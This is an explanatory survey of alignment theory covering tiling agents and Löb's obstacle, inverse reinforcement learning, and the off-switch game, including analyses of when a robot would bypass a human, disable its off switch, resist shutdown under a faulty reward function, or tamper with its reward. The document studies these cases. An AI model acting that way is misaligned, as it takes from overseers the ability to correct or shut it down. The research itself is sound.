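Yudkowsky wanted something like mathematical proof because small risks add up over many changes. Suppose each self-modification has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the agent's goals. After a million modifications, the chance that the goals have survived is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If the agent only tests each change on sample problems, it runs a risk of this kind every time. Proofs don't accumulate risk in the same way, because if the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is also true. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI's early changes to itself would take place inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for exact reasoning.

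The straightforward design gives the agent a fixed proof system T, a list of axioms and inference rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The agent takes an action only if T proves the action is safe. If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which we assume for simplicity is always safe.

### Löb's theorem

Write □P for the statement "T proves P", and T ⊢ P for the fact that T does prove it. Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, is

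$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box P\rightarrow P),\ \text{then } T\vdash P.$$

T can prove "if P has a proof in T, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. This is surprising, because one would expect a good proof system to be able to prove that statement for every P.

To see why it can't, suppose that T proves □P → P. Logicians have a standard method for constructing self-referential sentences, and they can use it to construct a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P, or "if S is provable, then P".

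1. Suppose S is provable. Then T also proves □S → P, because the two are equivalent. T can check the proof of S, so it proves □S as well, and the two together give P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → □P.
2. T proves □P → P by assumption. Combined with step 1, this gives □S → P.
3. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
4. Since S has a proof, T proves □S. Step 2 then gives P.

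Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is "0 = 1". A system that proves its own consistency has proved that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1.

### The obstacle

Suppose an agent A, which uses T, is considering whether to switch on a successor B that follows the same rule with the same T. A knows that B will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. To approve B, A must infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe" for every b that B might take. By Löb's theorem, T allows that inference only for actions that it already proves safe.

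If A checked all of B's possible actions in advance, it would hardly need B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. This requirement is natural, since anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player would play just as well. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses it under its original name, the Vingean principle.

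*Tiling Agents*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate, defines trust as being able to prove that a successor's conclusions will be true. An agent's inability to form this trust is called the Löbian obstacle. It applies even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent, such as the same agent tomorrow. One participant in the debate gave the example of an agent offered $10 to kill itself. A person would refuse because she expects her future decisions to be worth more than $10. An agent that can't show that its future decisions will do any good lacks this reason to refuse.

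The easiest workaround is to give the parent a stronger system than the child. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ contain everything in Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because it only has to trust a weaker system than its own. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred generations, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve any successor. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, although the purpose was to build something more capable.

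Starting higher only postpones this. A system that combines all the Tₙ can trust each of them but not itself, so an agent using it has to pick a successor with a particular number, say a million, and the countdown starts from there. Logicians can extend the hierarchy further with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

### Partial repairs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, though they thought this addressed the underlying puzzles only in part. One method, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ to T. It stands for an unspecified whole number, and for every statement φ about it there is an axiom

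$$\kappa>0\rightarrow\bigl(\Box\varphi(\kappa)\rightarrow\varphi(\kappa-1)\bigr).$$

The system T can now assume that whatever it proves about κ holds for κ − 1. The axioms that allow this don't lead to a contradiction, which can be shown by induction on κ. When κ is 0, they require nothing. If they are true when κ is some number n, then everything T proves is true for n, which is what they require when κ is n + 1.

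Suppose the agent takes an action only if it can prove that things will stay safe for the next κ steps, and it knows that its successor will follow the same rule. The axiom lets the agent conclude from the successor's proof of κ safe steps that κ − 1 steps will be safe. The agent's own step brings the total back to κ. The agent can therefore approve the successor, which can later approve its own successor in the same way, using the same proof system.

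The discount is useful because full trust would be dangerous. In one example, somebody in a line of agents must eventually press a button, but each agent may leave the job to the next. An agent with full trust could reason that its successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. If every agent reasons this way, nobody ever presses the button. Logicians call this the procrastination paradox.

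The paper extends its results to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, and very crudely to probabilities and expected utility. It leaves open what basic decision rule a self-modifying agent should use when it reasons with probabilities. A proof stays valid when premises are added, whereas new evidence can lower a probability. In a purely logical agent, one component can suggest actions and another can check the proofs, regardless of how the suggestions arose. Yudkowsky noted that this division fails for probabilities, because a component that suggests a bad action could select evidence that makes the action look good.

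An agent with limited computing power can't find the best action, so it needs some other standard for accepting a successor. Yudkowsky thought that accepting any successor above a threshold was too weak a standard. He also thought that computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's criterion for when a program should replace itself with another left too much unspecified.

### Steinhardt's objection

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had published on verifying the behaviour of robots, argued on the forum that MIRI hadn't thought concretely enough about the problem. People predict their own behaviour fairly well despite Löb's theorem, and he saw no reason AI systems should be different. Someone objected that people use rules of thumb, which often fail, instead of formal proofs. Steinhardt didn't think this explained the difference, because many of the logical obstacles also apply to rules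 of thumb.

He had a second example from formal logic. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. Computer scientists nevertheless prove useful facts about programs all the time. An AI system chooses its own replacement, so it can choose one that is easy to verify.

Steinhardt suggested dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and listing every move between regions that the new program might make. For example, a robot might be on a ten-metre ledge with a wall at 0 and a drop at 10. Within the first 5 metres, the new program moves it at most 2 metres in either direction. Between 5 and 9 metres, the program always moves it back by 1 to 3 metres. The robot can't leave these two regions, since 5 + 2 is less than 9 and every move from the second region is backwards by at most 3 metres.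 If it starts in either one, it will never fall, however long it runs. The check involves only a few regions, even though the robot has infinitely many possible positions.

Steinhardt advised responding to the failure of a very naive strategy by trying a less naive one and reading the literature on similar problems. He thought it was a mistake to develop a new subfield of logic to rescue the naive strategy. He was also wary of how easily the results came. MIRI had invented a form of decision theory for programs that prove things about each other, and new theorems were easy to find because nobody else studied it. He compared this to his hobby at school of inventing mathematical objects and working out their properties.

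### What the defenders answered

Paul Christiano, who had helped to refine the research on tiling, agreed that others had oversold a related result of his. But he thought Steinhardt had missed the point, which was that nobody had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", whether or not such reasoning is hard in practice. He described his own work on the question as plausibly, but not obviously, a significant contribution.

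Another researcher working on the obstacle responded to the comparison with program analysis. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but methods exist for many useful classes of programs, and MIRI had never claimed otherwise. Löb's theorem blocks one specific argument, that a successor is safe because it does only what it has proved safe. Steinhardt had proposed that every modification come with a proof of safety, which was also MIRI's starting point. A person finds that proposal reassuring because she believes that what has been proved is true, but the agent can't make the same inference about its own system.

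This answer works for the robot on the ledge because the verifier can limit every movement. But if the new program may also run any further program that it judges to be safe, the map of regions no longer limits what happens. The first AI system in a long series can't study the millionth in detail, because its successors will design that system on principles that the first doesn't understand. It therefore needs a general argument that each system builds only safe successors.

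The remaining disagreement was mostly about whether anyone needs a guarantee over so many generations, and whether only proofs could provide it. The same researcher imagined running a copy of Steinhardt's brain on a computer and letting it make billions of small changes to itself. The researcher expected the copy either to lose its values or to lack the confidence to make most of the changes. Steinhardt replied that there is probably some form of reasoning that resembles human reasoning, avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, and is safe enough for the task. Neither could give an example of such reasoning. The researcher admitted being unable to describe any real self-rewriting AI, and so could not describe one that faces this obstacle.

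A third participant asked whether an agent with a reliable safety check would refuse to replace a slow sorting algorithm with a faster one. It would under the straightforward rule, because it has to prove the whole successor safe. A rule that also accepts any change that provably leaves behaviour the same would allow the faster algorithm. The problem here comes from the choice of rule, as Steinhardt suspected. However, the second rule doesn't help when the successor is supposed to make better decisions than its parent.

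### Perfect chess and ten billion models

Yudkowsky conceded that the paper was far from describing how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing a device that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power, by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards to find the best move. Someone who can describe that device is still far from being able to build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But he argued that someone who couldn't describe it would be confused about chess and have no hope of building one with limited computing power.

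For chess, this seems right. The rules define the whole problem, and Deep Blue searched the same tree of moves as the perfect player, but less deeply, and estimated the value of the positions where it stopped. Removing the limit on computing therefore didn't change the structure of the solution. Nobody has shown that a real self-modifying system would approximate an agent that searches for proofs in the same way. Yudkowsky himself said that he couldn't be certain the analogy holds, and that every line of investigation has to start somewhere.

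One commenter objected that the tiling model was an arbitrary place to start. The Chinese economy is also a powerful process that improves itself, and so is a chess program that adjusts how it values positions according to which games it wins. A paper on how to stop either from getting worse might be equally relevant to AI. The commenter wanted an argument that the tiling model was more than just one of, say, 10^10 models that were about equally likely to be realised. Without such an argument, the commenter thought it would be better to wait until people knew what advanced AI looked like, and meanwhile to help capable and conscientious people into positions of influence.

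Yudkowsky replied that he would find a paper about a self-copying economy interesting too. He argued that an exact model, even a wrong one, lets people state precisely what it can't do. He considered AIXI progress because its definition let critics like him specify the anvil problem and other faults. If somebody listed five important properties that the tiling design lacks, he would count that as a success worth the effort. He also rejected the argument that a tiny chance of relevance justifies the work when the stakes are large.

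His reply works for AIXI because AIXI lacks a body that the world can damage, and every real agent has one. We can learn about AI from a flaw in a model only if real systems share the feature that exposes the flaw. For tiling agents, that feature is the need to justify trust in a successor by general reasoning, and the commenter was asking whether real systems will have that need.

### What later work settled

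Thirteen years ago, another participant, who worked on computer systems, suggested waiting a decade or two before judging whether MIRI's work had caught on.

Löb's theorem turned out to be less of a barrier than it first seemed. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. He did not show, however, that probabilistic agents tile. One defender had made a similar point in the forum debate, saying that using probabilities weakens the proofs that trust is impossible but does not prove that it is possible.

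Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, supplied part of what was missing. It is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one hasn't had time to work out. The usual argument for the laws of probability is that an agent who violates them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That argument assumes a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs. But an agent isn't irrational just because it would lose a bet on the billionth digit of π to a bookmaker who had calculated it. Logical induction therefore requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can exploit the agent for unlimited gains at limited risk.

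An agent that meets this standard comes to roughly trust its later beliefs. If it supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above 90%, it already gives the claim about 90% or more under that supposition, with an error that shrinks as it thinks for longer. This is close to the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proof systems.

However, this is trust in beliefs, and an agent also has to trust its decisions. Demski and colleagues want to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory, which follows the commitments that an earlier self would have made. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so its earliest self is a poor guide. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence that lists all of those probabilities is too long to be assigned one itself. In 2023, Martín Soto and Demski produced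 a version of the theory that Demski doesn't consider very good, and they didn't produce a tiling theorem.

*Understanding Trust* uses a less demanding definition of trust than the 2013 paper. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other agent. In the easiest result, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If only its outward behaviour affects how well it does, then for every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without self-modification and does just as well. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because a single choice settles everything, so the agent never has to trust a decision it makes at another time.

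They then considered an agent that chooses each action separately. Suppose it must choose a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first choice is erased before the second, but it knows which try it is on. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks that it chooses red on the other try with probability r, its expected payoff in dollars is 5r for red and 10(1 − r) for green. Red looks better whenever r is above 2/3, so an agent that starts with r above 2/3 chooses red both times and gets $5. It would do better to turn itself into an agent that chooses both buttons together. A tiling theorem has to assume that such situations don't arise.

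With that assumption and several others, Demski and colleagues sketched a proof that for any self-modifying action m,

$$E[u\mid m]\;\leq\;\max_{a}E[u\mid a],$$

where u is utility and a ranges over the actions that involve no self-modification. The agent reasons about its later choices without knowing what they will be, as the Vingean principle demands. But each modification may change its response to only one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew which choice that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the principle.

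Others have tried to weaken the assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent's estimate to fall short by a gap that vanishes on average as the agent learns. If the paper's proof holds up, it removes one of the least plausible conditions. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to programs that accept provably safe successors. Such a program at first fails to prove itself safe, but a small change to the set-up restores its trust in itself.

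Steinhardt was largely right about Löb's theorem. The obstacle applies to agents that act only on proofs in a fixed system, and agents that reason with probabilities can avoid it. Christiano was right that avoiding it would leave a gap, since the theorems of 2025 still assume much of the self-trust they were meant to explain. The gap may remain partly because so few people work on the problem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski invited people to work on it with him for ten hours a week and said he had no funding for the project.

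The case that this work matters for systems people build is weaker. Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice, and they offer no example of a real system that kept or lost its goals for the reasons they study. Like Yudkowsky in 2013, Demski doesn't promise absolute safety. According to *Abram Demski*, MATS's description of a research project he supervises in its training programme for AI safety researchers, it is impossible to prove absolute safety from no assumptions. Demski instead asks people to keep track of the assumptions behind a safety argument and connect them rigorously to its conclusion.

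## What theorems show about learning values from a human assumed to be nearly rational

Before an AI system can preserve its goals, somebody has to give it the right ones, and few people can write a reward function that covers everything they care about. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the need to write one by starting with a person's behaviour and looking for the reward function that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well.

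To do this, the program needs an assumption about how people's values lead to their actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three most common ones. The simplest is that the person always acts optimally. A more forgiving assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options exponentially more often:

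$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a in situation s and acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably she chooses the better action. If β is 1, she picks the better of two options 73% of the time when it is better by 1 unit, and 99.3% of the time when it is better by 5 units. The remaining assumption, maximal causal entropy, is similar, but the person also gets a bonus for being unpredictable.

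Noisy rationality is popular partly because it tolerates slips. A program that assumes perfect choices discards the true reward function after one slip, whereas under the formula a slip only makes that function less likely. The formula gives every action a positive probability, so the program can use maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) say in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that this works on large problems where methods that track a full probability distribution over reward functions struggle. Developers also use the formula to train reward models on people's comparisons of chatbot answers.

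But the formula treats mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose going to bed would be better for someone by 1 unit, but she watches another episode nine nights out of ten. With β = 1, the program infers that the episode is better than sleep by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. Another thousand nights of the same behavior would strengthen this mistaken inference.

### The off-switch game

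*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models the inference as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on parameters θ that only the human observes, though both players know how likely each value of θ is. The robot gains by learning θ, and the human gains by teaching the robot, so nobody has to program either behaviour separately.

This game is hard to solve. The original method plans over rules that specify what the human would do for each possible θ. With 5 actions and 10 values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or almost 10 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also works for some humans who aren't perfectly rational.

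*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human knows U and never errs, she allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, and the robot therefore waits.

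Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10-0.4e\times 10=6-10e,$$

which beats acting only while e is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10e, so the limit falls to 0.1. The limit is the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 90% sure will bypass a human who errs one time in five.

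Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the result for a rational human in general. Deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U might be positive and might be negative. Its advantage over the next best option is

$$\Delta=\min\{E[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;E[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\},$$

which in the example is the smaller of 6 and 4. If the robot is certain of U, it defers only if the human is perfectly rational.

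They then let the human be noisily rational and assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, the advantage of deferring becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and when the slope π′ is steep, meaning that her approval depends strongly on how good the action is. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

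Noisy rationality is a convenient assumption because it makes the human more reliable as the stakes rise. If β is 0.1, she errs 27% of the time over an action worth 10 or −10, but only 0.7% of the time over one worth 50 or −50. Someone judging a plan she can't understand may be no more accurate when the stakes are higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a toddler being driven to preschool by an autonomous car, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both the normal distribution and noisy rationality as typically unrealistic. It shows that for arbitrary beliefs and human errors, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

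Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. They also found that extra uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more as the number of available actions grows. In their game, they pointed out, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

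### A robot with a faulty reward function

The robot in the off-switch game may not know U, but it is right about how likely each value is. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, dropped the assumption that everything else in the robot's reward function is correct. (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and an AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.)

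In his games, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ. In the 5% of cases where the error is present and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers her expected payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases add at most 1.9 to her expected payoff, because she gains at most 2 in each, so it is negative whatever she does.

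Adding an off switch makes no difference. The robot treats the order to shut down as evidence about θ, and its faulty reward function tells it to carry on for both values. Carey then tried several repairs:

- **Hard-coding:** The robot shuts down whenever the human orders it to. She can now order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This gets her 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it.
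- **A large reward for shutting down:** The faulty robot accepts the shutdown, but so does a working one, which then does nothing useful.
- **Exact compensation:** The robot gets whatever it expected to earn by continuing. It allows the shutdown if avoiding the switch has a tiny cost, and it avoids the switch if there is a tiny benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

These numbers are invented, and Carey didn't estimate how often such errors occur. But the objection holds even if they are rare, because people want an off switch for when something else has failed. In the original game, the switch works only if the robot's beliefs and reward function are sound. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a robot that has no incentive to remove it. He thought such a system was feasible within the framework but didn't construct one.

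He also considered a proposed safeguard in which the robot obeys orders for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad action as the same. The robot predicts every order perfectly, passes the check, and then always performs the bad action.

### A robot that knows more than the human

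In the original game, the human also knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Without this assumption, even a perfectly rational human and a robot with the right reward function may do better if the robot sometimes bypasses her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI assistant that has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

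| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell the two kinds of code apart. She expects −1 from running the code on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does best if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

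Garber and colleagues proved that the original result still holds when the assistant's observations add no information to the human's, so there is an optimal way to play in which the assistant always defers. If instead the human's observations add no information to the assistant's, there is an optimal way to play in which the assistant never defers.

Between these extremes, the obvious remedies can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the human see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant asks less often. In other games, the assistant defers less when it has less information. Letting it send one more message can even change it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

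These proofs show that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open whether they are common. The proofs still assume a shared payoff, free human feedback, a single round and (in the main results) a rational human. When the assistant bypasses the human in these games, she benefits as measured by the shared payoff. The results are therefore worrying mainly if that payoff omits something she cares about. Garber and colleagues think this likely because payoff functions can't represent some complex preferences.

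*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure that a robot of this kind shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows everything she has observed.

More recent work has extended the game, but the results still depend on assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities from what she communicates. If she is fully rational, it never disables the switch. If she is only boundedly rational, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to leave the switch alone, as the example of the robot that was 90% sure shows.

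*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that simply maximises expected reward isn't corrigible if it can either switch itself off and get 0 for ever, or tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the highest normal amount. This is unsurprising given those options. The result holds even when the agent only partly observes its world, but how much it matters depends on whether a real system has anything like the tampering action.

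*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) addresses the difficulty of computing an optimal solution, in which the human chooses actions partly to teach the robot and the robot interprets them with that in mind. The paper gives an exact solution that a robot can compute while it works, for problems in which one step is enough to resolve its uncertainty. This solution does not cover people whose wishes take longer to discover.

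### Why behaviour and simplicity aren't enough

Carey's sign error was a programmer's mistake, but a program that learns from behaviour could arrive at the same error even if its programmer made no mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by her reward function R and her planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to work out both R and p from it.

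For every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π, because a planner can output π whatever the reward function is. An observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone.

Someone who drinks tea every morning may like tea and choose well. She may instead hate tea and always choose what she hates most, or she may have no preferences and drink tea automatically. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching her for more mornings won't show which is right.

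The second account sounds absurd, and a natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. The result depends on the programming language, so they need a condition on it. A few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing the signs of both, must never add more than c to the length. If c is small, two things follow:

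- Three trivial explanations are within c of the simplest possible one. In one, the person wants nothing and acts automatically. In another, she greedily maximises a reward for doing whatever she in fact does. The third is the same as the second with both signs reversed.
- For any explanation (p, R), the reversed explanation (−p, −R) is within c of it in length. Here the person wants the opposite of R and always plans against her own wishes.

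The trivial explanations score well on simplicity because they add only a few lines to the policy, which any explanation of the behaviour has to contain in some form. A sensible explanation also has to describe the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the trivial ones. The second result doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were very simple, the reversed one would be almost as simple.

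Christiano has made a similar argument about unlimited data. Even with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations, we would still need a way to extract any reasonable approximation of what she wants. He thought that researchers had made very little progress on this in general. The table would let us predict her perfectly, but a system meant to help her do better than she does now has to know which of her actions are mistakes.

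People do infer each other's wishes, and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share some assumptions about values and rationality that they can't have learned from observation alone. They want researchers to find a minimal set of these assumptions and give it to machines. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it rules out the person who always plans against her own wishes. The theorems show that a program needs some assumption of this kind, and that perfect predictions of behaviour won't reveal whether that assumption is right. They don't show that noisy rationality is a bad choice.

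### Which errors in the human model do little harm

Since no model of human behaviour will be exactly right, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors are harmless given unlimited data. Let f be the assumed model, which maps each reward function to a policy, and let g be the true mapping. They call f robust to g if, whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. A program that assumes f when people follow g then still learns a reward function equivalent to the true one. They also require that f identify the reward function up to equivalence when f is correct, and that people never behave in a way that is impossible under f.

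Suppose a learner assumes that a person with reward function R behaves according to f(R), but the person actually behaves according to g(R). Skalse and Abate proved that f is robust to a different g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. This means the real person has to behave as f predicts for somebody with equivalent values. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

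Under the first standard, the assumption of perfect choices tolerates no error. Two reward functions with the same optimal policies lead to the same behaviour in that model, so replacing one with the other never produces a person who behaves differently from what the model predicts.

The assumption of noisy rationality works under weaker conditions. If we want only the right optimal policies, it works if and only if people take every action with some positive probability and take the optimal actions most often. Their mistakes needn't follow the exponential formula. The person who stays up nine nights out of ten violates the second condition, because her usual choice is the wrong one.

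Even the stricter standard allows the observer to have the wrong value of β. An observer who assumes β = 1 when it is 2 will infer that every difference in value is twice its true size, which doesn't change the order of anything. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms this as part of an exact list of the errors each model is robust to.

An error about how people discount future rewards can do more damage. Suppose a person chooses between a prize worth 1 now and a prize worth 3 after two steps, and halves the value of a reward for each step of delay. The later prize is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to her now, so she slightly prefers the immediate one. An observer who knows the 0.75 figure but thinks she discounts by only 10% per step solves 0.81x = 0.75 and infers that the later prize is worth about 0.93. If he also knows that the immediate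 prize is worth 1, he concludes that the later one is worth less, when it is actually worth three times as much.

### Small errors, large consequences, and ten people landing a spacecraft

Skalse and Abate's conditions determine whether the inference is exactly right up to equivalence. An engineer may accept a nearly right answer, and Hong and colleagues asked whether a nearly right human model is enough to get one.

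In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of the human causes a large error in the inferred reward. This can happen for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any small positive number ε. There is always a possible human who differs from the model by less than ε in every situation and for every reward function, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible squared error. The difference between human and model is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. Every observed action is the one this human was most likely to take, so the result doesn't depend on unlucky data.

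Hong and colleagues' construction is artificial. They took the assumed model and made the human much more likely to take exactly the observed actions, but only if she has certain values. If this affects a narrow enough range of actions, her overall behaviour hardly changes. But the program is given only actions from that range, and it infers the wrong values from them.

Under milder conditions, the error is bounded. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward parameter θ* best explains the data under the correct human model. They also assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, for both the real human and the model. That means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some constant c > 0. Then, if θ̃ is the inferred parameter,

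$$E\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\leq\frac{2}{c}\,E_s\left[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right].$$

The right side is the average divergence between the human's policy π* and the assumed policy π̃, over the situations the human visits. If c is 1 and the average divergence is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.1. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

Roughly, the concavity condition excludes people who find an action less attractive as a reward parameter rises, then more attractive as it rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, although it seems natural. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

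The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a person who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, they limit the divergence to

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.95 and a true one of 0.9, this comes to 100. A model that had the person choosing completely at random would have a divergence of at most ln 5, or about 1.6. The formula shows that small errors eventually become harmless, but a designer couldn't use it to certify this model.

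The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In small grid worlds, simulated people were short-sighted or overestimated their control over where they moved. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, simulated players misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In each case, when the simulated person differed only slightly from the model, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

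Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program had to infer the landing pad's position from this behaviour. It started with a model of a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in more of the imitated human policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the model got closer to the human one, and there was no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake.

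This is good evidence that the worst case isn't typical, at least in simple tasks. But the program had to infer only one number, and the models improved along a direct path towards a human policy that the researchers already had. A team that has to guess at people's biases could correct one and introduce another. The researchers also knew that the players wanted to land on the pad, so they didn't have to tell values and mistakes apart.

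A wrong model can still be useful. Skalse and Abate note that when a program only has to imitate somebody, it doesn't matter much whether the inferred reward function matches her real intentions, as long as it helps the program reproduce what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that treating people as rational is often a good enough approximation in economics. The inferred reward has to be more accurate when a system pursues it in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. Hong and colleagues couldn't bound a robot's performance in such situations, because some new environments greatly amplify a small error in the inferred reward.

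### Whether preferences are the right target

All of these theorems assume that the person has a reward function for the robot to find, but there is some evidence against this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people reported different values depending on the order of the questions, and in which they changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An observer who fits one fixed reward function to such a person has to treat some of her answers as errors, and has no obvious way to decide which.

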